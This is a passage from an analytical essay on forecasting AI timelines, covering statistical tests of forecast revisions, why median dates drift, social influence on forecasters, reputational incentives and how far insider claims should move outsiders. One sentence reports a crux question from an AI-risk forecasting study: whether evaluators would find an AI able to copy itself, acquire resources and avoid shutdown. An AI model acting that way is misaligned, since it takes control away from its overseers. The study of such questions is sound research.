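| 0.5 to 0.7 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0 |
| 0.7 to 0.4 | 0.09 | −0.03 | 0.12 |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.04 | 0 | 0.04 |
| 0.6 to 1 | 0.16 | 0.24 | −0.08 |
| Total | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.08 |

This forecaster moved about a third more than expected, but that doesn't prove the forecaster made a mistake. Someone watching two fair coin tosses and estimating the chance of two heads starts at 25%, where uncertainty is 3/16. If the first coin lands tails, they drop to zero and stay there, with a movement of 1/16. If it lands heads, they go to 50% and then to 0% or 100%, with a movement of 5/16. The average movement is exactly 3/16, but even with perfect reasoning, they move more than that half the time and less the other half.

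Total movement, the sum of the squared changes in a forecast, has to be very large before a single path is suspicious. Augenblick and Rabin prove that a rational forecaster who starts at 50% has at most a 5% chance of exceeding a total of about 2.07, and their numerical work suggests that the true cutoff is near 1.31. Reaching 1.31 would take about eight moves between 30% and 70%. Low movement in a single path is never suspicious, because a rational forecaster can go from 50% to certainty in steps so small that their squares add up to almost nothing.

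Averaging over many questions helps because the lucky and unlucky paths cancel, leaving what is systematic. As a rule of thumb, Augenblick and Rabin recommend relying on the average only when total movement is at least 3. A rational forecaster would need about a dozen resolved questions, all starting at 50%, to produce that much. The same standard applies to forecasts published once a quarter, as if the news had also arrived once a quarter, so nobody has to observe every change of mind.

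A forecaster who never looks at a whole category of evidence can pass the test, since their beliefs are still rational given what they did look at, so passing doesn't prove good judgement either. Calibration can't replace the test, because someone who reacts only to the latest news and forgets everything earlier can be perfectly calibrated while changing their forecast far too much.

In real data, people's probabilities move too much. Augenblick and Rabin analysed 593,218 probabilities that 3,408 volunteers gave for 291 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. Movement was 20% greater than the fall in uncertainty. Careless reporting would explain this only if the answers of someone who believed 50% varied with a standard deviation of about 13 points, which seems implausible. Among the more active forecasters, a person's excess movement in the first half of the year had a correlation of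 0.71 with their excess movement in the second half. The organisers paid the volunteers for taking part, not for accuracy, so people with more at stake might do better.

Prices on the betting exchange Betfair moved only 4.6% too much during sports matches, and excluding the smallest bets reduced the excess to 1.2%. The baseball website Fangraphs, which calculates each team's chance of winning from similar past games, moved its probabilities about 7% too little.

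It also follows that forecasters should become more certain, on average, as the date of the outcome approaches. Professional economic forecasters seem to do this. Tracy, Clements and Rich (2024) found that the variance these forecasters state for a given outcome declines as the horizon shortens. A single update can increase uncertainty without violating this principle, so the AI Futures Project did not violate it by becoming more confident in August 2026 and then changing its mind in November.

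### Median dates can slip without any mistake

All of this holds for the probability of a fixed event, but a rational forecaster can sometimes predict which way a median date will move.

Suppose AGI has a constant hazard of 6.93% a year, meaning that its chance of arriving in the next moment is always the same, provided it hasn't arrived already. The chance that it still hasn't arrived after t years is e^(−0.0693t), which falls to one half at t = 10, so the median arrival date is ten years away. If five years pass without AGI and the forecaster learns nothing else, the hazard is still 6.93%. The median is therefore still ten years away, five years later than the original median date. The chance of arrival by that original date has fallen from 50% to 1 − e^(−0.0693 × 5) ≈ 29%.

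The forecaster has made no error. At the start, there was a 29% chance that AGI would arrive in the first five years, which would raise the probability of arrival by the original median date to 100%, and a 71% chance that it wouldn't, which would lower that probability to 29%. The weighted average is 0.29 × 1 + 0.71 × 0.29 ≈ 0.50, the same as the original probability. The median seems biased only because we are looking at the futures in which AGI failed to arrive, since people would no longer be publishing timelines if it had.

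A forecast that stays ten years away can therefore be honest, at least for a while. After thirty years without the predicted event, the forecaster would have seen an outcome they originally gave a one in eight chance, and should start to doubt the 6.93% rate.

How much later the median should move depends on the shape of the forecast. If a forecaster gave a probability q of arrival by now and it hasn't happened, their new median is the date by which they had originally given a probability of (1 + q)/2. In August 2026, Lifland gave AC a 10% chance of arriving by June 2027. If June 2027 came without AC and he had learned nothing else since August, his median should move to his old 55th percentile, which is somewhat later than his old median of January 2030. If a forecaster's median doesn't move for several years, they have therefore either seen a little evidence for earlier arrival or forgotten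 to account for the time that had passed.

Medians can also move predictably before AGI could arrive. A forecaster might give 60% to a fast trend that would bring AGI in 2028 and 40% to a slow one that would bring it in 2040, and know that they will find out next year which is right. Their median today is 2028, and next year it will either stay there or move to 2040. They can predict now that it will move almost five years later on average, but they still have no reason to change it.

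The mean arrival date has the martingale property, but it's of little use here because anyone who gives any chance of "never" has an infinite mean. Augenblick and Rabin also show that a rational forecaster's expected value can move by any amount unless we know something about the range of possible outcomes. Probabilities don't have this problem because they always lie between 0 and 1.

Forecasters can solve this in practice by publishing the chance of arrival by fixed dates, as Greenblatt did in August 2025 for the starts of 2029 and 2033. Anybody can then test successive forecasts for the same date without guessing how much of each change came from the passage of time.

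### Kokotajlo's four moves

In the AI Futures Project's log, Kokotajlo's median moves earlier four times in a row between 2018 and 2022, from 2070 to 2027. If each move were equally likely to go either way, four moves would all go in the same direction 2 × (½)⁴ = 1 time in 8, so this run is not very unusual. Six moves in one direction would be needed to get below the usual threshold of 1 in 20.

Suppose instead that a sluggish forecaster has a 70% chance of repeating the direction of their last revision. They would produce four moves in the same direction 0.7³ ≈ 34% of the time, compared with 12.5% for the coin flips. The run is therefore about 2.7 times as probable if the forecaster is sluggish as it is if they are efficient, a figure called the likelihood ratio. Someone who initially thought Kokotajlo was equally likely to be sluggish or efficient would end up at about 73% for sluggish.

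The test is weaker than even that suggests. Two of the medians are Lifland's rough conversions from other numbers, and one change mixes two milestones. Treating revisions as coin flips is also only a convenience, since the example of the politician's observer shows that rational revisions needn't be equally likely in both directions. The passing of time can't explain this run of revisions toward earlier dates, because it pushes medians later, though with a median of 2050 or 2070 that push would have been tiny.

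Using more of the log makes the evidence look stronger and then weaker again. Up to January 2026, the log contains eight moves with only one change of direction. If the direction of each move were a fair coin flip, one change or none would occur 1 time in 16. In April 2026 Kokotajlo moved his forecast earlier again, which made two changes in nine moves, and two or fewer would occur about 1 time in 7. A conclusion that depends this much on one extra update is weak, particularly since two of the later moves are so small that they could partly reflect how Lifland turned a bare year into a date.

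A test with low power will usually miss a real fault. Augenblick and Rabin measured the power of two tests by simulating forecasters who give every piece of news about 15% too little weight. With ten questions, the movement test caught these forecasters 13% of the time and wrongly flagged a rational forecaster 6% of the time. With a hundred questions, it caught them 63% of the time. A test for correlation between successive revisions, similar to Nordhaus's, caught them 8% of the time with ten questions and 14% with a hundred. It did badly partly because long runs of revisions in the same direction come from forecasters who absorb news late, not from those who permanently discount it. Kokotajlo's AGI forecast is one question, and it hasn't resolved.

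A positive correlation shows that the forecaster had information they weren't fully using. They may think slowly or give new evidence too little weight at first. They may also have privately changed their mind but held back a big revision to avoid looking erratic or to stay close to their colleagues, which economists call herding. Even a clear failure wouldn't show which of these was the cause, because they all produce the same series of forecasts.

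Revisions that keep going in one direction also have a fairly innocent explanation. The martingale property concerns forecasters' own expectations, so someone who starts with a badly mistaken view can update flawlessly and still move in one direction for years as the evidence corrects them. A better-informed outsider could have predicted every step, but the forecaster couldn't. A median of 2070 may simply have been a poor starting point in 2018. The movement test rarely detects this kind of error. When the simulated forecasters started at 60% instead of the correct 50% and made no other error, the test detected the problem only 6% of the time with a hundred questions.

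### Weak and strong evidence

The same person can both overreact and underreact to evidence. In *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021) told 500 people online that a computer had picked one of two decks of cards, each with equal probability. For example, diamonds might make up 60% of the green deck and 40% of the purple deck. A participant who saw the computer draw a diamond from its deck should then have put the chance that the deck was green at 60%. The economists varied the decks to create 16 strengths of evidence, from almost worthless to nearly conclusive.

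Participants overreacted to weak evidence, where the correct answer was below about 64%, and underreacted to stronger evidence. The economists' fitted curve puts the typical participant's answer at about 54% when the correct answer was 52.5%, and at about 83% when it was 90%. Participants treated the weakest evidence as if it were twice as strong. The economists think people are unsure how strong any piece of evidence is, so they treat all of it as closer to moderate. Participants who scored better on a short reasoning test made smaller errors in both directions, as did those who had already played more rounds.

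The switch corresponds to a likelihood ratio of about 1.8. Most AI news probably falls below that. A typical model launch or benchmark score is not nearly twice as likely if AGI comes by 2030 as it is if AGI doesn't, so we should expect forecasters to overreact to each one. When participants saw three cards at once, however, they gave too little weight to the number of cards. Five independent pieces of evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1.5 each combine to about 7.6, which is enough to raise a probability from 50% to 88%. A forecaster could overreact to every launch and still underestimate the combined evidence from a year of launches. That would fit Zvi's complaint that most of the people who revised their dates in November 2026 had had the evidence for months.

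The card task is easier than forecasting AI in one respect, because participants knew exactly what was in each deck. An AI forecaster has to guess how informative a launch is before deciding how far to move, and the experiment doesn't measure how well they guess. But Augenblick and colleagues found the same pattern among people with real money at stake. In sports betting and in options on the S&P 500 share index, prices moved too much when the outcome was far off and each day's news was weak evidence about it. In the last two weeks or so, option prices moved by about the right amount or too little.

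These opposite errors can cancel in an average. Augenblick and Rabin found that movement on Betfair was close to the rational amount over whole matches, with clear overreaction early and underreaction near the end. A forecaster with both habits could pass the movement test while getting nearly every revision wrong.

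## What experiments and economic data show about social influence on forecasters

Kokotajlo and Lifland have both revised their dates partly because of people they talked to. AGI hasn't arrived, so nobody can yet check whether those conversations made either of them more accurate. Psychologists and economists have studied the same behaviour on questions with known answers, from Swiss crime figures to company earnings. They mostly find that individuals become more accurate after seeing other people's estimates. The group's average improves much less reliably, and sometimes it gets worse.

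### Guessing after seeing other people's guesses

Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011), in *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, put 144 students in Zurich into groups of twelve and asked each group six questions, such as how many murders the Swiss authorities had registered in 2006. Every student answered each question five times. Between rounds, they saw none of the other students' answers on two questions, the group's average on another two, and everyone's earlier estimates on the last two. They sat in separate cubicles and earned money only for accurate estimates, so there was no reward for conforming.

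When students saw other people's estimates, their own converged, which sharply reduced the group's diversity (the variance of its estimates). The collective error (the squared distance between the group's average and the truth) hardly changed, but the students became more confident. The truth also ended up nearer the edge of the group's range, so an observer typically had to count one more estimate on each side of the middle to include it.

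These quantities obey a simple identity:

collective error = average individual error − diversity

If diversity falls and the collective error stays the same, the average individual error must have fallen too. Suppose three forecasters predict 2028, 2032 and 2042 for a milestone that arrives in 2030. Their average is 2034, so the collective error is 4² = 16. The average individual error is (4 + 4 + 144)/3 ≈ 50.7 and the diversity is (36 + 4 + 64)/3 ≈ 34.7. If they talk and all settle on 2034, the average individual error drops to 16, but the collective error is still 16. Anyone who looks only at the final forecasts will see three people agreeing on a date four years too late, whereas the original range included the correct year.

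Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017), in *Network dynamics of social influence in the wisdom of crowds*, found that the group could improve as well. They recruited 1,360 people online for an experiment that Becker's dissertation, *The Network Dynamics Of Social Influence In The Wisdom Of Crowds* (2018), describes in full. Most participants joined networks of 40, where they estimated quantities such as the calories on a plate of food, saw the average answer of their direct contacts, and revised twice. In 13 decentralised networks, everyone had the same number of contacts. In each of 13 centralised networks, one randomly chosen person had far more contacts than anyone else. The other 320 participants revised their answers alone.

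| Measure | Change in decentralised networks | Change when people revised alone |
|---|---|---|
| Spread of estimates (standard deviation) | −43% | −3% |
| Average individual error | −23% | −3% |
| Error of the group's median | −12% | Not significant |
| Error of the group's mean | −10% | Not significant |

The results of the two experiments differ less than the papers' titles suggest. Both found a large loss of diversity, and other researchers who reanalysed the Zurich data found that individual error had fallen there too. The dispute is over whether the group as a whole became modestly more accurate, and Becker argues that the Zurich experiment was too small to detect such a gain.

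### Who moves and who stays put

Becker explains the gain with a model in which people take a weighted average of their own estimate and their contacts':

new estimate = α × own estimate + (1 − α) × contacts' average

Here α is the weight a person gives to their own view. If everyone has the same α and the same number of contacts, people converge on their starting average, so the group's mean does not improve. If the more accurate people have a higher α, they move less than the others and pull the mean towards the truth. The results roughly fit this second case. People with larger initial errors made larger revisions, even after allowing for how far each person started from their contacts (a correlation of 0.25). The mean improved more in decentralised networks where this tendency was stronger.

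This mechanism stopped working in the centralised networks. The group's mean moved towards the central person's first estimate, and the correlation between the initial gap separating the two and the mean's movement was 0.92. This was about as likely to hurt accuracy as to help it, because the central person was chosen at random.

In a hypothetical network of 40 forecasters, 39 say 2034 and one says 2028. The 39 see only the early forecaster's estimate, and the early forecaster sees all of theirs. If everyone gives equal weight to their own forecast and the average of the forecasts they see, they will all say 2031 after one round, so one person will have moved the group's average by almost three years. If all 40 had the same number of contacts, the average would stay at 2033.85 because the early forecast would count no more than any other.

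But a central person doesn't always make a group less accurate. *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence* reanalysed four datasets covering 2,885 people and found that the effect of centralisation depends on how the first guesses are spread out. In the Zurich data, for example, the true number of murders was 198 and the median first guess was 170, but a few enormous guesses raised the mean to 838. Over all six questions, the ordinary mean was closer to the truth than an individual's first guess only 21% of the time. A group like that could do better by copying a random member than by moving towards its mean. Timeline forecasts are also skewed to the right, so averaging dates can give one or two very late forecasts too much influence. Averaging the probability of arrival by a fixed year avoids this.

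Becker's mechanism also works only if the people who hold firm are right. *Networked crowds answer tricky questions poorly* calls a question tricky if people tend to answer it confidently but wrongly. The groups' final accuracy depended strongly on how tricky the question was, and most of the learning came from participants who had said they were undecided. On a tricky question, the confident people keep their answers and the others move towards them. Nobody knows whether the date of AGI is a tricky question in this sense, and we can't tell from how confident forecasters are.

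People could avoid following the wrong person if they knew who was usually right. Almaatouq, Noriega-Campero and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Adaptive social networks promote the wisdom of crowds*, with two experiments of about 700 people each. Groups of twelve estimated the correlation in 20 scatter plots. Some participants unknowingly received much clearer plots than others. In the first experiment, everyone saw everyone's scores. Groups whose members could choose whom to follow had 17% less individual error and 18% less group error than groups with fixed contacts. The gains were about twice as large after people had a few rounds to learn whom to trust.

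The second experiment varied how much participants knew about the scores. The correlation between being accurate and having followers was 0.62 when participants could see everyone's scores and 0.2 when they could see none. The people who were best before any discussion improved by 12% when the scores were public, but didn't improve when they weren't.

Timeline forecasters are much more like the group without scores. They can check each other's forecasts of benchmarks and revenue, but nobody has a score for predicting AGI. People may instead follow forecasters who have a well-written argument, a senior job or one famous correct prediction. The experiment gives little reason to expect these to be as good a guide as 20 rounds of scores.

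### Earnings forecasts on Estimize

On Estimize, a website where professionals, amateurs and students predict companies' quarterly earnings, people forecast one after another. The finance researchers Zhi Da and Xing Huang tracked what users looked at before they forecast. Those who viewed more of other people's forecasts gave less weight to their own information. Their individual forecasts became more accurate, but the consensus, the average of everyone's forecasts, became less accurate.

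Users who choose to read other forecasts may differ from those who don't, so Da and Huang also ran experiments with Estimize in which they hid other people's forecasts for randomly selected stocks and users. According to WashU's *Research on the wisdom of crowds*, the Estimize consensus beat the Wall Street consensus nearly 57% of the time when users could see each other's estimates and 64% of the time when they couldn't. These results convinced Estimize to start hiding forecasts in November 2015.

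Social influence can make individual forecasts more accurate while making their average less accurate. Suppose three forecasters have equally good private information, with independent errors that have a mean square of 1. If they forecast separately, the mean squared error of their average is 1/3. If they instead publish in turn, and the second and third each give half their weight to their own information and half to the average of the forecasts already published, the first forecaster's information makes up 62.5% of the final average, the second's 21% and the third's 17%. The average individual error falls from 1 to 0.64, but the consensus error rises from 0.33 to 0.46 because the first forecaster's mistake is in all three forecasts, so averaging reduces it less.

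Publishing first therefore has much the same effect as being at the centre of a network. Da said in Mendoza College of Business' *Following the crowd* that herding did the most damage when influential users forecast early, and that the wisdom of the crowd disappears if everyone copies one user.

The Estimize findings are consistent with Becker's. People in his decentralised networks all gave an independent answer first, then revised at the same time, and no one had more influence than anyone else. AI forecasters publish months apart and know who has already published what, so their situation is closer to Estimize before 2015.

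### Why reputation pulls both ways

Economists who forecast for a living also care about what clients and employers will think of them. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2004), in *The Strategy of Professional Forecasting*, compare two ways this could distort a forecast, by moving it towards what everyone already expects or away from it.

Forecasters move toward the consensus because they want to seem well informed. Suppose everyone expects some event in 2040, but a forecaster has private evidence pointing to 2030. She trusts the evidence and the common expectation equally, so her honest forecast is 2035. If clients take forecasts at face value, they will infer from 2035 that her evidence pointed to 2030. When the event happens, they will judge her by how close that evidence was. But she expects the event around 2035, so she would rather they thought her evidence pointed there. She can get this result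 by publishing 2037 or 2038, which is only about half as far from 2040 as her honest forecast.

This works only while clients are naive. In theory, if they understand her incentives, her forecasts become vague instead of biased. Meloso, Nunnari and Ottaviani tested the theory in a laboratory experiment, reported in *Looking into Crystal Balls*. They found that people reported more truthfully when the outcome was more uncertain, and also when those judging them assumed they were always truthful.

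*Rational Bias in Macroeconomic Forecasts* (Laster, Bennett and Geoum, 1999) models how competition for attention pushes forecasters with identical beliefs to publish different forecasts. In the model, occasional clients go to whoever did best last time. Suppose 100 forecasters agree that growth has a 20% chance of being 1%, a 50% chance of being 2% and a 30% chance of being 3%, and that those who turn out to be right share the new business equally. If they all say 2%, each has a 50% chance of getting a hundredth of it. Anyone who switches to 3% has a 30% chance of getting all of it. Once 20 forecasters say 1%, 50 say 2% and 30 say 3%, each can expect a hundredth of the new business, and no one gains by switching. Readers would then see a wide range of forecasts from people who agree completely.

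Laster and colleagues studied twenty years of American growth forecasts and found that the consensus was more accurate than nearly every individual forecaster, yet many forecasters regularly made forecasts far from it. Independent forecasting firms, which have the most to gain from publicity, deviated more than economists at banks and industrial companies. A forecaster who cared only about accuracy would presumably have noticed the consensus record and stayed closer to it.

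In *Macroeconomics Forecasts and Microeconomic Forecasters*, Lamont found that economists made more radical and less accurate forecasts as they became older and more established. His data covered 118 economists and 15 models between 1971 and 1992. According to the University of Chicago Magazine, economists' growth forecasts were a further 0.22 percentage points from the consensus for every ten years of experience, which is considerable when growth is often only 2% or 3%.

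But *Macroeconomic Forecasts and Microeconomic Forecasters in the Survey of Professional Forecasters* (1997) repeated Lamont's test on a survey run by the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia and contradicted his result. The paper attributes the conflict to the fact that the Philadelphia survey, unlike *Business Week*, the source of Lamont's data, doesn't publish forecasters' names alongside their forecasts. If that explanation is right, it supports the idea that reputation drives the bold forecasts, because an anonymous forecaster can't become famous for one.

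None of these economists studied AI timelines, where the incentives probably vary a lot from person to person. A little-known writer could make a career out of being the only one to predict the right year, while a researcher whose colleagues all expect AGI around 2030 might feel foolish publishing 2050. So a forecast's distance from the consensus isn't enough to show whether the forecaster followed others or reached the date independently.

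### When talking helps, and how far to move

The best evidence in favour of discussion comes from the Good Judgment Project, which collected the geopolitical forecasts that Augenblick and Rabin analysed. It randomly assigned some volunteers to work alone and others to online teams, and the teams were more accurate. Team members could share news and explain their reasoning, whereas the Zurich students saw only numbers. The questions also resolved within months, so people soon learned whose judgement to trust. The project called its best performers superforecasters and put them into teams of their own.

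In *Small Steps to Accuracy*, Atanasov and colleagues (2020) studied the size of updates in the same tournament, using more than 400,000 forecasts on almost 500 questions over four years. The most accurate forecasters updated often and in small steps. Weaker ones tended either to repeat their first answer or to make rare, large changes. This fits Augenblick and Rabin's finding that the tournament's forecasters revised their forecasts too much overall.

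Much of the small updaters' advantage came from better first forecasts, which left them with less to correct, and the frequent updaters also looked up more information. Moving in small steps therefore won't necessarily make a forecaster accurate. Someone who starts with a median of 2070 and finds strong evidence for 2030 should not spread the revision over ten years.

Forecasters in that tournament were also revising the probability that an event would happen by a deadline. A modest change in such a probability can look huge when expressed as a date, as it did when Lifland converted Kokotajlo's earliest forecasts into medians. Atanasov and colleagues' result therefore can't show that a forecaster whose median moved by several years was careless.

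Groups and individuals can also make opposite mistakes about the same news. In *Over-reaction in Macroeconomic Expectations*, Bordalo, Gennaioli and colleagues (2017) tested whether forecast revisions predicted later errors. Individual economists typically overreacted to their own news, while the consensus underreacted to their combined news. Both can happen if each person sees a different part of the evidence. For example, four forecasters might each see a different piece of news that justifies bringing a date forward by a year. If each moves by a year and a half, they have all overreacted to what they know, but their average has moved only 1.5 years when the combined evidence justifies four. They could do better by sharing the news they had seen, whereas sharing only their new dates would leave all four at 1.5 years.

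### Two attempts to change minds about AI risk

The two experiments closest to AI timelines concern the chance of catastrophe, and participants in both discussed much more than numerical forecasts. In summer 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which brought together superforecasters and experts on various threats to humanity. Participants first forecast alone, then spent months exchanging arguments online and revising their forecasts. The discussion did little to bring the groups closer together. At the end, the median AI expert still gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 0.38%.

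The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) followed this with a much smaller project in April and May 2023, summarised in *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*. It recruited 22 people who disagreed about AI and asked them to work out why. The concerned participants were all experts in the field, while the sceptics were mainly superforecasters. By the end, the median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was 20% in the concerned group and 0.12% among the sceptics. Neither group had moved substantially towards the other.

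The participants also looked for questions that would resolve by 2030 and could change their minds. One of the best they found was whether independent evaluators would conclude that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. They expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap between them. Their forecasts for longer periods were much closer. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) stresses that even some of the sceptics saw a real chance of catastrophe within the next thousand years. The median forecast for severe harm from AI over that period was 30% among the sceptics and 40% among the concerned group. These figures use a broader definition of harm that includes a collapse in human wellbeing.

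The journalist Dylan Matthews concluded that the disagreement can't come from a lack of information or of contact with opposing views, because the project supplied plenty of both. His conclusion is reasonable, but FRI chose these people because they disagreed, and anyone who still holds an unusual view after years of public argument is likely to be hard to persuade. The project appeared in a peer-reviewed journal as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (2025), but 22 people are too few to establish how persuadable AI forecasters are in general. A similar experiment on timelines would not necessarily fail, because two people can expect AGI in the same year and disagree completely about whether it will kill everyone.

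### In a community where everyone knows everyone

Kokotajlo changed his forecast date overnight after talking to Greenblatt, who already shared most of his assumptions. FRI's participants spent two months with people who didn't share most of theirs, and barely changed their forecasts. These situations are very different, and the first is only an anecdote. If the pattern is general, though, we should expect forecasters who talk often to end up close together while still disagreeing with outside sceptics. Agreement within such a group would then be weak evidence that the sceptics are wrong.

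People probably also conform more when they know one another. Becker describes a classic 1955 experiment by Deutsch and Gerard, in which people conformed to a group's wrong answers much less when they were anonymous than when they could see each other. The participants in Zurich and in Becker's networks were anonymous strangers, so their results may understate the pressure on people who share an office or a group chat. But friends can ask each other for reasons, which those participants couldn't do.

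Averaging published forecasts improves accuracy less when the forecasters' errors are correlated. If the errors of n equally good forecasters all have a correlation of r with one another, their average is only as accurate as the average of n/(1 + (n − 1)r) independent forecasts. The fifteen forecasts on FutureSearch's chart would be worth fewer than two independent ones if the correlation were 0.5, and about four if it were 0.2. Nobody has measured the real correlation. Some of it must come from forecasters reading the same METR charts, so it would not disappear if they stopped talking to one another.

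Forecasters could easily copy the remedy that worked on Estimize. They would write down their dates before seeing anyone else's, publish them, then talk and publish a second set. The first set would be better for averaging, and the second would probably be more accurate for each person. The AI Futures Project took a step toward this in August 2026, when Kokotajlo disclosed that his doubling time for uplift was partly deference to Lifland and Greenblatt. A reader combining his forecast with theirs can change that doubling time back to the figure from the surveys of Anthropic's staff, to avoid counting their opinions twice.

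## What company staff know and how far their word should move an outsider

In August 2026, Kokotajlo partly deferred to Lifland and Greenblatt, who see mostly the same evidence as he does. Staff at AI companies, by contrast, can see evidence that nobody outside has seen. Anthropic's staff, for example, had been using the company's Mythos Preview model since 24 February 2026, six weeks before its announcement on 7 April, according to the AI Futures Project. Even then, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported, Anthropic had no plans for a general release and gave early access to just over 40 organisations, so that they could fix security flaws before attackers had a similar tool.

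### What a head start is worth

Insiders may know how well an unreleased model performs, how much it speeds up their colleagues, which training methods have worked, and how much computing power the company has ordered. They usually learn about models and staff productivity weeks or months before outsiders do, because companies tend to publish some of this when they announce a model. Orders for computing power let them see further ahead, since data centres take a year or more to build.

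Having data that is a few months newer makes little difference to a distant forecast date. Suppose an insider and an outsider extrapolate the same trend, but the outsider's latest figure is three months old. If the outsider treats it as current, her date will be three months too late. If she allows for its age and the trend has continued, she will get the same date as the insider.

Inside access is more valuable when a new model breaks the trend, as Mythos Preview did. The AI Futures Project's figures imply that it arrived about half a year ahead of schedule. But one model isn't enough to tell whether progress has jumped once or become permanently faster. A single jump would bring a forecast date forward by about six months, while a permanently faster trend could do so by years.

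Some disagreements are about things that no existing model can show. In Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, Greenblatt argues that AI can speed up engineering a lot before it has much effect on the overall rate of AI progress. He expects the large acceleration only once AI is more capable. Anthropic's staff can see the first effect in their own work, but in late 2025 they had no more experience of the second than he did. They would hear about an algorithmic breakthrough at their company before he would, though he thinks breakthroughs big enough to break the trend in software engineering happen about once a decade.

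### What Klein and Roose heard in early 2025

Insiders' private views often reach the public through journalists. One example is *The Government Knows AGI is Coming* (Klein, 2025), a podcast episode of 4 March 2025 by the New York Times columnist Ezra Klein. Klein said that for a couple of months people from AI companies and government had been coming to him, "independent of each other", to warn that AGI was close. They had once expected it in five to fifteen years and now expected it within two or three. He said they had changed their minds because of the products they were releasing and what they were seeing at work, and that he thought they were right.

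Klein's guest was Ben Buchanan, the Biden White House's former adviser on AI, who had also contacted him. Buchanan pointed out that he had held no corporate position when he saw "trend lines that looked very clear". But he was less certain than the episode's title suggested. He gave the usual definition of AGI, a system that can do almost any cognitive task a human can, and said he wasn't sure we would quite see that in the next four years or so, though he expected something like it.

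Klein also had evidence of his own. He had asked OpenAI's Deep Research tool for a report on the American constitution and party politics, and in minutes it produced one he rated at least equal to the median of what his research teams could do in days. A listener can weigh this separately because it doesn't depend on what anyone at a company told him.

His colleague Kevin Roose made a different prediction that month in *Powerful A.I. Is Coming. We’re Not Ready* (Roose, 2025). He expected one or more companies to claim that they had created AGI, probably in 2026 or 2027 and possibly in 2025. He also expected arguments over whether it was real AGI, so his dates were for an announcement. The same column, also titled *Why I’m Feeling the A.G.I* in The New York Times, quoted Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had left OpenAI the year before, as saying that expecting AGI this decade had become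 "a near-consensus". Roose had learned what people in the field believed, but how much weight that consensus deserves depends on the evidence and reasoning behind it.

Critics objected within weeks. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of claims about AI, agreed that AGI would matter a lot when it came, but in *Ezra Klein's new take on AGI* he argued that Klein was far too certain it was imminent. The technology writer Max Read worried more about the effect of repeating such claims. In a Columbia Journalism Review interview, *Q&A* (2025), he argued that journalists who announce AGI's approach help the companies raise money. Read accepted that people in the industry really do talk this way, but thought reporters should keep some distance from such talk.

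### How far one person's word should move you

Suppose you give a 50% chance that Automated Coder (AC) will arrive by the end of 2028, and a company employee tells you that it will. How far you should move depends on how likely they would be to say this if it were true and if it were false. Say the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.6, where the second is high because people at AI companies often expect AI to arrive soon even when it won't. The likelihood ratio is 0.9/0.6 = 1.5, so your odds go from 1:1 to 1.5:1 and your probability from 50% to 60%. Someone who started at 10% would go to about 14%.

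The 0.6 matters as much as the 0.9. If the employee would say "soon" only 30% of the time when it was false, the ratio would be 3 and your probability would rise to 75%. If they would say it 90% of the time whether or not it was true, your probability would not change.

An employee who says "not soon" should move you much further. With the original figures, they would say this 10% of the time if AC were coming by 2028 and 40% of the time if it weren't. The likelihood ratio is then 1/4, so your probability falls from 50% to 20%. You can reasonably give more weight to an insider who disagrees with their colleagues than to one who agrees, provided they have seen the same evidence.

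If a second employee who works from the same internal charts also says "soon", you could have guessed their answer. They might say "soon" with probability 0.98 if the claim is true and 0.96 if it isn't, which raises your 60% by only about half a percentage point. If you treated ten such people as independent, you would multiply your odds by 1.5 ten times and reach 98%.

The evidence from Klein's sources may not be independent, even if they approached him separately, because staff at different companies read the same papers and talk to one another. Buchanan told Klein that people from the labs discuss their techniques at some San Francisco house parties. If the government officials formed their views partly from company briefings, their accounts would add little to what company staff had said.

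### Selection, money and secrecy

There are good reasons to think the 0.6 is high. People who believe AGI will arrive soon have more reason to join an AI company than people who think it's fifty years off. Engineers who expect nothing dramatic are also unlikely to call a columnist to say so. Klein could therefore have heard from many alarmed people even if most staff had doubted that AGI was near.

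Selection into these jobs biases what staff believe more than how their beliefs change. Klein's sources presumably already held their jobs when they expected AGI in five to fifteen years, so the jobs alone can't explain why they came to expect it in two or three. Their change of mind was better evidence than the new date, but it was still weak, because colleagues can change their minds together and many forecasters, including Kokotajlo, moved their dates later over the rest of 2025.

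Money can distort what people say too. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published a long essay in 2024 that called AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible". According to The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*, he launched it alongside an investment fund for AGI. An investor in AGI benefits when other people find it plausible. But he may have started the fund because he believed his forecast, in which case the investment is a sign of sincerity. An outsider can't easily tell which explanation is right, and a sincere investor can still be wrong.

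People who resign have less of that incentive. Axios' *AI insiders are sounding the alarm* (2026) described two departures in one week of February, including that of an OpenAI researcher who cited ethical concerns. Leaving a well-paid job makes someone's worry more credible, but the worry may not be about timelines. People who leave in protest are also likely to be more alarmed than those who stay.

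A company's public warnings can differ from its conduct. In Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), the New York legislator Alex Bores complained that technology companies often pay lobbyists to oppose what they support in public. He pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in several states. This is a reason for caution about corporate statements, but it is little evidence about timelines, because a company could sincerely expect AGI in two years and still dislike audits.

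Secrecy causes a different problem, because insiders who keep the rules can often share a conclusion but not the evidence for it, and outsiders then can't check their reasoning. In June 2024, 13 people, including Kokotajlo, signed an open letter asking AI companies to let staff raise safety concerns. Eleven of them were current or former OpenAI employees. The signatories asked for open criticism so long as nobody disclosed trade secrets (New York Post, 2024). But the results of an unreleased model or the design of next year's training run may well be trade secrets, and forecasters want to see these most.

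### Deference cascades

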